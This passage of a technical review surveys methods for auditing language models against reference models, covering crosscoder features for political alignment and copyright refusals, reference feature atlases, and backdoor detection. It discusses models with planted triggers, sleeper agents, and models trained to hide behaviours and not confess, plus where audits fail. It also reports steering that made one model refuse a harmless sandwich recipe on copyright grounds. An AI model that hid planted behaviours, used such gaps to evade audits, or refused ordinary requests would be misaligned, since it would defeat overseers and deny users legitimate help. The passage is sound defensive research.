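The first comparison of real models was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The most striking Qwen feature concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Without steering, Qwen declined to explain the events of 4 June 1989, when the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. Negative steering made it mention the use of the military and civilian casualties, while positive steering made it defend the government's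 actions as a way to maintain "social stability and national unity".

The automatic description of this feature began "Terms and phrases related to Chinese human rights issues, political dissent" and went on to list persecution of activists and religious groups. An auditor who read only that might have expected the feature to make Qwen more critical of the government. Steering with it had the opposite effect, which is a good reason not to dismiss features based on their descriptions.

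On 30 questions about sensitive topics, positive steering raised the rating for alignment with the CCP and negative steering lowered it, while the answers stayed coherent. Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries. Steering with the Hong Kong feature made Qwen answer "What's on your mind?" by pledging loyalty to the principle of "patriots administering Hong Kong".

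In Llama, the researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Positive steering turned balanced answers into praise of American superiority, but negative steering had no interpretable effect. In both cases, steering the other model changed almost nothing. This control is limited because an exclusive feature has no decoder vector in the other model. The test presumably used a translated vector, and a failed translation would also have little effect.

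To rule out general features for propaganda or national pride, Jiralerspong and Bricken also steered the models on questions about other countries. Qwen's output mentioned the Communist Party, and when Llama was asked to describe Italy, its output described the United States. Some of these tests used extreme strengths. A strength of 1 adds a feature at the highest level it reached in the training text, and the Italy example used 5. The effects of steering with the CCP feature are more convincing because they appeared at strengths between about 0.5 and 2.

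The findings also varied from one training run to the next:

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
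| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Not found | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 |

American exceptionalism appeared in four of the five dedicated runs, counting a looser match in the 3% run, a feature for persuasive language about American politics and achievements. The ordinary crosscoder found a broad CCP feature, but it ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so someone reading from the top of the list would probably have stopped long before reaching it. As with ordinary SAEs, results vary between seeds, and the remedy is to train several crosscoders and pool their exclusive features.

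### GPT-OSS compared with a DeepSeek model

The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, turned up a GPT-OSS feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't anticipated this feature, whereas they had looked for the political ones because of earlier research. Without steering, GPT-OSS refused to write the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. With strong negative steering it agreed, but in such cases it mostly invented the text, and its answers became much less coherent. Positive steering made it apply copyright concerns to harmless requests, including one for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe.

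This is the best evidence so far that the method can find a difference nobody was looking for, but anyone who had asked both models for song lyrics would have noticed this one.

GPT-OSS also had an exclusive feature that made it call itself ChatGPT, but this happened reliably only at strengths that made its answers incoherent. The DeepSeek model had a feature for CCP alignment that worked much like Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken present this as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but the model is built on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates, so it may have inherited the feature. The result shows that the method can find the feature again against a different reference, but not that Chinese developers independently produce models with such a feature.

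### Most exclusive features lead nowhere

The political and copyright features are a tiny fraction of what the crosscoders returned. Since there were too many exclusive features to read, Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude describe each one and flag those that seemed relevant to safety:

| Exclusive to | Active and interpretable | Flagged | Highlighted, with clear steering effects |
|---|---|---|---|
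| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |

Most of the flagged features concerned general topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many came in pairs, one in each model. For example, Llama and Qwen each had supposedly exclusive features for attempts to bypass safety rules, yet refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behavior through different internal mechanisms. It is at least as plausible that the method failed to match equivalent features, or that the quota of exclusive features forced it to split shared ones. The political features had no counterparts in the other model's reserved group, which is some evidence that they reflect a real difference between the models.

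An auditor can shorten the list of candidate features by correlating the activations of the target's reserved group with those of the reference's. If a feature in one group is active on the same text as a feature in the other, the two probably represent the same concept. This check takes little effort and should remove many false positives before anyone starts steering.

The flagging step is riskier. Claude's instructions listed discrimination, deception and security vulnerabilities as examples of harmful content, and common idioms as an example of harmless content. A feature for a planted trigger phrase would probably have an equally harmless description, so a human would never see it. Ranking features by their steering effect, or reading all the target's exclusive features, would be safer. At a minute each, reading the exclusive features, about 6,550 in total, would take nearly three weeks,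 compared with more than a year for the whole dictionary.

### Differences a crosscoder can miss

The features for CCP alignment and copyright refusal affect many ordinary conversations, whereas a hidden objective might have much subtler effects. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had received narrow fine-tuning, such as training to believe a false fact or conceal a secret word. They report that BatchTopK, designated shared features and dedicated features all fail to isolate such small changes reliably. Their version adds a loss term that trains the non-shared features to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations, $a^{\text{tuned}} - a^{\text{base}}$. It found features that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten of their test models. But subtracting activations makes sense only for related models, and there is no comparable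 fix yet for independently trained ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken also didn't test their method on a real model with a planted behaviour.

A model can also behave differently because it uses familiar features at different times. Yu and colleagues studied student models that learn from a teacher model's scores on the students' own writing. The training gave the students no new features, but it changed when they used existing ones. One student's feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often. Decoder vectors can't show this change, and neither can the feature strengths, because the crosscoder computes them from all the models together. Yu and colleagues' method needs both the original and the trained student in the crosscoder. They put one student's activation in both students' places, keep the teacher's activation fixed, and see which features become active, then repeat this with the other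 student's activation. An auditor who has the target's base model could try the same method, with the reference model in the teacher's place.

Finally, some text never reaches the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken match tokens by extending the shorter piece of text until both models' pieces agree, so "198" and "9" in one model pair with "1989" in the other. If the pieces never agree, the procedure drops the rest of the text. This happened in only 8 of 1,000 samples for Llama and Qwen, but six of the eight contained unusual characters, which a planted trigger might also contain. The training loss also leaves out any activation whose norm is more than twice the batch median. Both rules are sensible for training, but an auditor should record everything they exclude and examine it separately.

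## Auditing a new model against a panel of reference models

A crosscoder usually compares the target with one reference, so a feature may look exclusive to the target only because that reference lacks it. Using several references makes this mistake less likely. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) build one dictionary (the atlas) from several models that researchers have already studied, then describe each new model in terms of it. In their tests, the method identified three planted objectives, but only with prompts that already exposed those objectives.

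### Building the atlas and attaching a model

Puri and colleagues built their Concept Atlas from a single model. Wu and Che's atlas uses a panel of models, and an audit with it has four stages.

**Train one dictionary on the panel.** All $k$ panel models read the same text. At each matched token, an encoder $E$ combines their activations $a^1, \dots, a^k$ into a single list of feature strengths $z$, and each model $m$ has its own decoder $D^m$:

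$$z = \operatorname{BatchTopK}\big(E(a^1, \dots, a^k)\big), \qquad L = \sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{\|a^m - D^m z\|^2}{\|a^m - \bar a^m\|^2}$$

Here $\bar a^m$ is the model's average activation. Dividing by the variance stops models with large activations from dominating the training.

**Label the features once.** For each feature, the researchers store the passages that activate it most and a description written by a language model, which they treat as a hypothesis. They also record how strongly each panel model supports the feature, based on the length of its decoder vector:

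$$s_{m,j} = \log \frac{\|d^m_j\|}{\operatorname{median}_l \|d^m_l\|}$$

**Freeze the atlas and attach the target.** The panel and the target read the same neutral text, and the auditor fits only a linear decoder $D^\star$ for the target. The method is ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights:

$$D^\star = \arg\min_D \sum_t \|a^\star_t - D z_t\|^2 + \lambda \|D\|^2$$

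The strengths $z_t$ come entirely from the panel's activations, so $D^\star z_t$ predicts the target's activation from the panel's. The auditor therefore has to run the whole panel on every text in the audit.

**Train a second dictionary on the unexplained remainder.** The auditor subtracts the prediction and trains an ordinary SAE on what is left:

$$r_t = a^\star_t - D^\star z_t$$

The features of this second dictionary have no labels yet, so the auditor has to interpret them from scratch.

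### What the auditor gets

The atlas gives the auditor a support profile, which lists how strongly the target supports each labelled feature, next to the values for every panel model. This can show that the target makes unusually little use of a familiar concept. For example, one atlas has a feature for severely harmful requests, such as those about bombs or assault. Its support was 0.16 in Qwen, the target, and between 0.41 and 0.71 in the four panel models. Wu and Che suggest that weak support for a safety feature can indicate a missing or altered safety mechanism. But Qwen's support for a feature about hybrid technologies was even lower, at 0.09, while the panel's ranged from 0.33 to 0.69. An auditor should therefore compare a low value with the target's values for harmless features before treating it as a sign of a safety problem.

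Steering gives better evidence that the labelled features are meaningful in the target model. Wu and Che looked for atlas features that were more active after a refusal than after the start of a compliant answer. Steering with ten of them raised refusals of harmful requests from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. The panel for each test excluded the steered model, so features learned from other models transfer to some extent.

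The remainder dictionary lists features that the atlas did not predict. Wu and Che describe these as outside the panel "by construction", unlike a crosscoder's exclusive features, which depend on a cut-off for the lengths of decoder vectors. But the remainder features are outside the panel only in the sense that the fitted decoder did not reproduce them, so the panel models may still have the same concepts.

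### Two models left out in turn

The experiments used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. Testing the method on a model requires an atlas trained without it, so Wu and Che trained two. Atlas A left out Mistral, and Atlas B left out Qwen. Each had 65,536 features and was trained on 150 million tokens of web text, using activations from 60% of the way through each model's layers.

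To measure the fit, they calculated how much of the variance the atlas left unexplained. They also replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction and measured the rise in its next-token prediction loss. Mistral and Qwen each appear once as a panel member and once as the model left out:

| Model | Unexplained, in the panel | Unexplained, left out | Rise in loss, in the panel | Rise in loss, left out |
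|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 35% | 59% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 53% | 73% | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Wu and Che argue that the poor fit in Atlas B measures how much of Qwen the other four models fail to cover, rather than a general weakness in reconstructing Qwen, because the same Qwen activations fit much better when Qwen was in the panel. The support profiles are consistent with this, since Qwen stood out from the other models even as a panel member. Mistral's profiles had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to those of the panel models (1 is identical), while Qwen's averaged 0.34.

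A model in the panel has two advantages over one left out. The dictionary can learn its concepts, and the encoder can use its activations to set the feature strengths. Ognev and colleagues attached new models to their frozen dictionary, either with an encoder and a decoder or with a decoder alone. Without the encoder, the fit relative to an SAE trained for the model alone fell from 98% to 80% for Gemma 3 and from 97% to 88% for Qwen3.5. Most of the decoder-only shortfall therefore came from having to predict the new models' activations from those of other models, and little of it came from missing features. With an encoder, the dictionary fit Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B as well as a dedicated SAE did, although the panel contained no Tencent model.

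These results come from smaller models and a different dictionary, so the numbers may not carry over to Wu and Che's atlas. Still, a poor decoder-only fit is weak evidence that a model has unfamiliar concepts. Leaving out Mistral increased unexplained variance slightly more (24 percentage points) than leaving out Qwen (20 points). Qwen stands out in how much its predictions change, and we don't know whether a few important directions or many small ones cause that.

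A model's family also doesn't reliably predict how well the model will fit. Kim and colleagues screened candidates for their common space by fitting a linear map to Llama's activations and checking how often the map identified the matching text among 4,096 options. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. Qwen3-4B passed, even though it is a later relative of the model that fitted so badly here.

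The remainder also contains plenty of material that isn't foreign to the panel. The atlas left 31–53% of the variance unexplained even in the panel's own members. Part of this comes from a few coordinates with enormous values, which are hard to reconstruct and especially prominent in Qwen. Training a remainder dictionary for a panel member too would be a useful control. The features in that dictionary can't be from outside the panel, so they would show how many ordinary features to expect in the target's list.

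A possible improvement is to learn the shared and private features together, so that the private dictionary isn't left with everything the shared one reconstructs badly. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for image models. Their method gives each feature $j$ a learned gate $g_j$ between 0 and 1, which divides its strength between a decoder that all the models share and one that is private to model $i$:

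$$\hat a^i = (g \odot z^i)\, D^{\text{shared}} + \big((1-g) \odot z^i\big)\, D^{\text{private}}_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The shared part explained 54% of the variance on average, and both parts together explained 60%. The shared decoder also explained about half the variance in CLIP, a model that took no part in training. But the private decoders belong to the models used in training, so an auditor would still need a further step to find what is unusual about a new one.

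### Three planted objectives

Wu and Che tested the remainder dictionary on objectives they had planted. They fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, to make six altered models, one for each combination of base model and objective. The three objectives were promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory that planets move in circles upon circles, and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion.

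For each one, they fitted $D^\star$ on neutral text and collected answers to two sets of prompts, one that brought out the planted objective and one that served as a harmless control. They then trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on the remainders from these answers and ranked the features by how much more active they were on the first set of answers than on the control answers.

The top feature matched the planted objective in every run, with three random seeds for each of the two model families. In the dessert model, for example, passages that activated the leading features included "signature mousse cakes". On the three altered Mistral models, Wu and Che also trained two alternatives, an SAE for the target alone and a crosscoder that compared it with Llama:

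| Method | Training for each new target | Average rank of the best matching feature | Activation on objective answers relative to controls (median of top six features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference atlas | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 | 8.5 times |
| SAE on the target | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 times |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 times |

(The atlas figures include the Qwen models. Training the atlas itself is a separate cost, which the auditor pays once.)

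They then combined the decoder vectors of the six highest-ranked features into one direction and suppressed it while the models wrote their answers. The share of answers that expressed the planted objective fell from 1.00 to 0.59 at a strength of −14, to 0.05 at −15 and to zero at −16. Suppressing the direction only while the models read the prompt had no effect, even at −64.

### What the auditor already knew

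In this test, the auditor had prompts that made the models express the objective in every answer. Anyone who read a few of those answers would have noticed the mousse. Even counting words would probably have revealed it, since "Lunaria" presumably never appears in the controls. The experiment therefore shows that the atlas can locate the internal features behind a behaviour the auditor has already seen, but not that it can discover a hidden objective.

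The researchers also trained the dictionary on the same answers they used for the ranking. For the dessert objective in Mistral, these provided 17,056 tokens, 59% of them from answers that promoted the dessert. With about four tokens per feature, it would be surprising if none of the features represented the mousse. The alternatives were trained on 400 million tokens, far more than 360 transcripts contain, so they presumably learned mostly from general text, and their 4,096 features also had to cover everything else a model represents. A fairer comparison would train an SAE on the same transcripts without subtracting the atlas's prediction. If that SAE also ranked the objective first, the panel would have contributed nothing to the result.

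The last column of the table is another reason to doubt the atlas's advantage in rank. The leading features from the SAE and the crosscoder separated the two sets of answers slightly better than the atlas's did. Those two methods ranked lower only because their highest-ranked features didn't count as related to the objective. The comparison also covered only three objectives and one model family, so the atlas's advantage is suggestive at best.

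The planted objectives also show that a feature can end up in the remainder even when the panel models represent the same concept. Llama and Gemma surely represent Ptolemy's epicycles, yet an epicycle feature topped the list, probably because of how Wu and Che fitted the decoder. For the altered Mistral models, they used 300 neutral documents, which gave 52,622 matched tokens for an atlas with 65,536 features. If a feature is never active in those documents, ridge regression gives it a weight of zero, because any other weight adds to the penalty without improving the fit. Everything the target represents about that concept then ends up in the remainder, even if the panel models represent it well. An auditor can reduce this problem by fitting the decoder on much more text, including ordinary text about the subjects of the audit.

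The fall to zero when the objective is suppressed is also weaker evidence than it appears. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, which would by itself stop the model from recommending a fictional dessert. Their controls started at zero and stayed there, so they couldn't have revealed any damage. Steering with random directions of the same size would have been a better control, particularly because most of the effect appeared suddenly between −14 and −15.

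Planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about baking. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, then averaged the differences. An AI agent with access to these averages identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed enough unrelated text into the training data. They were also minimal or absent after broad training of the kind that turns a base model into an assistant. A hidden objective that arose during ordinary training might therefore be much harder to find than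 a planted one.

A realistic test would start without any hint about the behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with other tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and taught them not to confess. An AI investigator had up to ten guesses at what was hidden. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. Showing it the SAE features that were active on 50 generic prompts gave little benefit for any type of model. It succeeded most often, in 58% of runs, with a tool that had another model write many varied text openings for the target to continue.

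Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found it in 87% of runs when the models had learned it from documents and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. When the models had learned it from example conversations and had received the stronger kind, the tool's advantage over plain chat largely disappeared. *AuditBench* did not test the atlas, but its results are a good reason not to assume that Wu and Che would have succeeded without the helpful prompts.

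Without such prompts, the auditor would have to read the remainder dictionary directly. Wu and Che also trained dictionaries on neutral web text for the unaltered models, with 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. Spending a minute on each feature would take about six working days for Mistral and nearly three working weeks for Qwen. If the neutral text never brings out the objective, the dictionary may not have a feature for it.

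### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che's other main result is about a behaviour nobody had planted. They used the remainder dictionaries trained on neutral text and ranked the features by comparing 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones about institutions. The atlas features were similar for both models and covered subjects such as protests, surveillance and media regulation. The remainders differed more. Mistral's leading features concerned denying protest permits, surveillance as a response to terrorism, and sanctions, while Qwen's concerned emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and arguments that put law and order above individual rights.

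They then suppressed the Qwen features while the model wrote. On one set of political prompts, the share of answers in which the model refused to engage fell from 1.00 to 0.64. On another, the share that framed a social issue in terms of law and order instead of individual rights fell from 1.00 to 0.42. Answers to 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and weather were essentially unaffected.

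This is more interesting than the planted objectives because the dictionary had not learned from the political transcripts. It also fits with Jiralerspong and Bricken's finding of a political feature in a later Qwen model. But each measure covered 1,000 answers to only 20 prompts. Wu and Che had also chosen prompts on which Qwen always showed the behaviour, so any disturbance to its political answers could only lower the numbers. The control topics, recipes and weather, are too remote from politics to reveal such a disturbance. Better controls would have been prompts that Qwen should refuse for other reasons, or opinion questions outside politics.

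Wu and Che also don't report how the panel models answered the same prompts. If Llama framed many of these issues in terms of law and order too, the features might not explain any difference in behaviour between the models. Mistral, after all, had its own cluster of political features in the remainder.

They present the finding as relative to the panel, not as a judgment about Qwen's values. The remainder consists of the features in Qwen that the atlas built from Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo did not predict. All four of those models come from American or European developers, and the same features might have looked ordinary against a different panel. They recommend that audit reports always name the panel, the prompts and the rules for selecting features.

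### How a related model can make a finding disappear

A small made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose one coordinate of the target is 2 on political text that puts order before rights and 0 on all other text. The four panel models represent whether a text is political but not how it frames the issue. Ignoring the ridge penalty, the best the atlas can do is predict the average for political text, which is 1 if both framings are equally common. A fifth model, related to the target, then joins the panel and brings a feature for the order-first framing:

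| Text | Target | Prediction, four models | Remainder | Prediction, five models | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest, order first | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Protest, rights first | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remainder dictionary can learn a feature for the order-first framing when there are four models, but not when there are five, because with five models the remainder is zero everywhere. The auditor therefore loses the finding even though the target hasn't changed.

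The −1 in the second row is also a problem for the four-model result. The target's coordinate is 0 on the rights-first text, but the atlas predicted 1, so subtracting the prediction leaves −1. The remainder dictionary could learn a second feature that responds to rights-first text and points in the opposite direction. An auditor might then report two features where the target has one. Checking whether a feature's direction is also present in the target's original activations would catch this mistake.

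The order-first framing now appears in the support profile instead of the remainder, as a feature with strong support in the target and its relative and almost none in the other four models. An auditor who reads only the remainder would miss it, so it makes sense to also list the atlas features with uneven support. With more relatives in the panel, the support looks less uneven, and if every reference shares the framing, neither list shows anything unusual.

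In practice, adding a single related model might not be enough to remove the finding from the remainder, because the atlas, like other shared dictionaries, favours concepts that many of its models have. If the dictionary is too small, training may leave out the related model's concept, and the target's version would stay in the remainder. The outcome can therefore depend on the size of the dictionary as well as the choice of panel.

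An auditor can use this dependence by building one atlas with the suspected relatives and another without them. If Qwen's political features disappear from the remainder when another model from the same developer is added to the panel, but not when an unrelated model is, that would suggest that Qwen and its relative got the framing from a common source, such as shared training data. The auditor would have to train and label a second atlas, then match its features to those of the first by the text that activates them, because the feature numbers won't correspond.

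## Detecting planted triggers by comparison with reference models

Wu and Che's atlas identified planted objectives only with prompts that already elicited them. Backdoors are harder to find because the target misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger that the auditor doesn't know. Several methods look for backdoors by comparing the target with other models. They assume that models which agree on ordinary inputs will disagree on inputs that trigger planted behaviour in one of them. Some need only a model from a second supplier, while others need the complete training data. Most have been tested mainly on small image classifiers.

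### Why a trigger should break the agreement

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the problem as a game. An attacker picks a function $f$ that answers yes or no to any input. Chance then picks a trigger $x^*$, and the attacker builds a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the opposite answer at $x^*$ but almost always agrees with $f$ elsewhere:

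$$P\big(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender has no clean copy to compare with, so it predicts the function's output on that input from the function's outputs on a random sample of inputs. If the actual output differs from the prediction, the defender reports a planted trigger.

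The sample must be neither too small nor too large. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the attacker's class of functions, a measure of how flexible the class is. With about $m$ samples, the prediction is wrong with probability at most $d/m$. But the sample may include inputs on which $f^*$ differs from $f$, with probability at most about $m\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a sample of 30,000 keeps each risk to about 3%. Repeating the prediction with new samples and taking a majority vote lowers the risk further. In this game, a rarer backdoor is easier to detect because the samples are less likely to include inputs that trigger it.

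This result assumes unlimited computing power. Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. Their defender also has the triggered input, a large advantage that most auditors lack. Goldwasser and three co-authors showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect without such an input, even with full access to the model. So no method in this section can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. In practice, the auditor has to find an input close to the trigger or use a comparison that doesn't need one.

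### Two suppliers and no trusted model

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, consider a customer who orders the same model from two suppliers and trusts neither. The customer has clean data but no clean model, and searches for a patch that makes the two models disagree when it covers part of a picture $x$:

$$x' = m \odot p + (1-m) \odot x$$

The mask $m$ selects which pixels to replace, and the pattern $p$ supplies the new content. The search adjusts both to lower the CKA between the models' activations, push the output towards the attacker's presumed target, and keep the patch small. (The paper's printed formula would reward high CKA, but its text makes the intention clear.)

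CKA is bad at finding rare triggers in ordinary data, but here every picture carries the candidate patch. If the patch makes one model classify every picture as a ship, that model no longer distinguishes cats from lorries, while the other still does. In an image classifier, CKA at the deepest layer tested was 0.87 for clean models and 0.43 for backdoored ones.

Such a patch may be an ordinary adversarial input, a pattern that fools a model although nobody planted it. The customer therefore fine-tunes both models on a tenth of the clean data and tries the patch again. If the patch's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the customer flags the model, because clean training tends to weaken a planted association. In six tests on different models, this step cut the false positive rate from 10–30% to zero without lowering the detection rate.

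The same step could wrongly pass a backdoored model as clean, though. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors in language models can survive standard safety training. If fine-tuning doesn't weaken a backdoor, this test would misclassify its trigger as an adversarial input.

Compared with the best earlier detectors, Lie Detector improved detection accuracy by 5.4% for ordinary image classifiers, 1.6% for models that match images with text, and 11.9% for models that write text about images. The 1.6% is hardly a difference, since each test on those models used ten clean and ten backdoored models, so one model changes the accuracy by 5%. None of the tests used a text-only language model, whose discrete tokens would make the search for a trigger harder.

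Wang and colleagues mention that both suppliers might cheat, but report no separate experiment on this. If the suppliers plant different backdoors, the method should still work, because a patch that triggers one model's backdoor doesn't affect the other. The customer would need to search for a trigger in each model separately. If both plant the same backdoor, perhaps because they bought the same poisoned data, both models classify every patched picture as a ship and the disagreement mostly disappears. The part of the search that pushes the output towards a target might still find the patch, but that part doesn't compare the models.

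### Repeating part of the training

With more suppliers, the customer can look for a majority among the models they return. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) divide a training run into short stretches and have several servers repeat some of them from the same starting weights. Honest servers return similar models, which differ only through chance effects such as the order of the data. A server that also trains in a backdoor returns a model unlike the others.

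In the main experiment, eight of the 16 servers were malicious, each with its own backdoor. The 16 servers' models form 120 pairs, 28 of them between honest servers. The customer doesn't know which pairs these are, but assumes that at least half the servers are honest. The customer sorts all 120 distances and takes the 28 consecutive ones with the smallest variance as the honest cluster. An honest server should have at least seven distances that fit this cluster, one for each other honest server. The customer checks the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tests whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution.

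The Zest distance compares how the models' outputs change when parts of reference images are hidden. CKA also separated honest from malicious servers but took more computation.

Over 15 runs, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly, and its one error was flagging an honest server as malicious. It also classified all five servers correctly in a small test with BERT. It needed about six honest servers to exceed 95% accuracy. A customer with only three suppliers can send each one the same job five times, which worked when one of the three was malicious.

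In the test with three suppliers, the malicious supplier returned five copies of one backdoored model, so the test also gives some evidence about collusion. The method still succeeded because ten honest models outnumbered the copies. Jia and colleagues expect many errors once colluding servers match or outnumber honest ones. For example, if eight of 16 servers returned identical backdoored models, all 28 distances between those models would be zero. The backdoored models would then form the tightest cluster, and the customer would flag the honest servers.

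Repeating only part of the training can also miss a backdoor. One of their training runs had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Repeating nine of these on each of 15 extra servers would take as much compute as three more full runs, but would have only a 20% chance of covering a backdoor planted in a single step, although later training might well erase such a backdoor. The method also requires control over the training, so it can't check a finished model from a developer who used private data.

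### The training data and the recipe

An authority that knows exactly how a supplier should train a model can train its own reference models. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection agency that anonymously orders an image classifier, specifying the data and the training recipe. The agency then tests the classifier for semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a natural kind of picture instead of a patch. For instance, a backdoored classifier for animals and vehicles might also label fruit and vegetables as "horse".

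The agency first trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. The clean ones differ only in their random seeds, which shows how much honest models vary. Each model $\theta$ then gets a score, its median distance from the clean models $\theta_i$ (excluding itself):

$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}_i\, d(\theta, \theta_i)$$

The distance $d$ that worked best starts with the scores that each model gives to the possible classes. For every test picture, the agency computes the cosine distance between the two models' lists of scores, and $d$ is the standard deviation of these values over all the pictures. The agency calls a model poisoned if $s(\theta)$ is above a threshold, which it chooses to maximise Youden's $J$ on its own models:

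$$J = \text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} - 1$$

Guessing gives a $J$ of 0, and perfect classification gives 1. Berta and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one model at a time and classifying it with the help of the others:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mild adversarial training | Strong adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imagenette (ten kinds of photograph) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

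With 28 models, a $J$ of 0.86 means 26 correct answers. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the model, generally made the two groups easier to separate, so the agency should ask for it. $J$ was lower for a classifier of 100 people's faces, at 0.50 with ordinary test pictures and 0.71 with training pictures.

The test pictures used for the table contained no triggers, so the poisoned models must also have differed from the clean ones on ordinary pictures. Berta and colleagues found that poisoned models often assigned unfamiliar pictures to the poisoned class, even when they weren't the kind the attacker had chosen. This is encouraging, but the attacker had added a whole category of pictures to one of only ten classes. A few examples of a trigger phrase in a language model's training data might change the model much less.

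Preparing the references costs about 100 times as much as training one model, although the agency can reuse them for as long as the test stays secret. This is too expensive for the largest language models, and outside auditors rarely have the training data or recipe. A high score also doesn't prove that a supplier planted a backdoor, because cutting training short to save money could also raise the score.

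### A public model thought to be clean

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a method for finished language models. It needs the target's weights, a public reference model believed to be clean, and a collection of harmless prompts. The auditor fine-tunes the reference to imitate the target's activations on these prompts:

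$$\min_\theta \sum_x \sum_l \frac{\|a_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - a_l^{\text{target}}(x)\|^2}{\|a_l^{\text{target}}(x)\|^2}$$

Here $x$ runs over the prompts, $l$ runs over the layers, and $\theta$ stands for the reference's weights. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator.) The researchers used 3,000–30,000 examples from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The trigger presumably never appears in these prompts, so the reference doesn't learn the target's response to it. Like the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game, the auditor learns what the target normally does to notice departures from it.

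The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks them by the gap that remains at the last token, before either model has written anything. The gap can be the straight-line distance between activations or the cosine distance:

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(a_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, a_l^{\text{target}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still learn something about it, because related prompts also tend to have large gaps. The researchers trained one model to answer with a Voldemort quote whenever a user showed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't trigger the quotes, but their gap was about six standard deviations above normal. For a sleeper agent triggered by a deployment tag, phrases such as "you are now deployed" had some of the largest gaps.

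Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote without being told about any backdoor. However, the researchers had specified a few of the groups themselves because they were close to the triggers, so the test wasn't entirely blind. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The ranking's quality is 1 if the most relevant groups come first:

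| Hidden behaviour | Target | Ranking quality (cosine) | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors triggered by meaning | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
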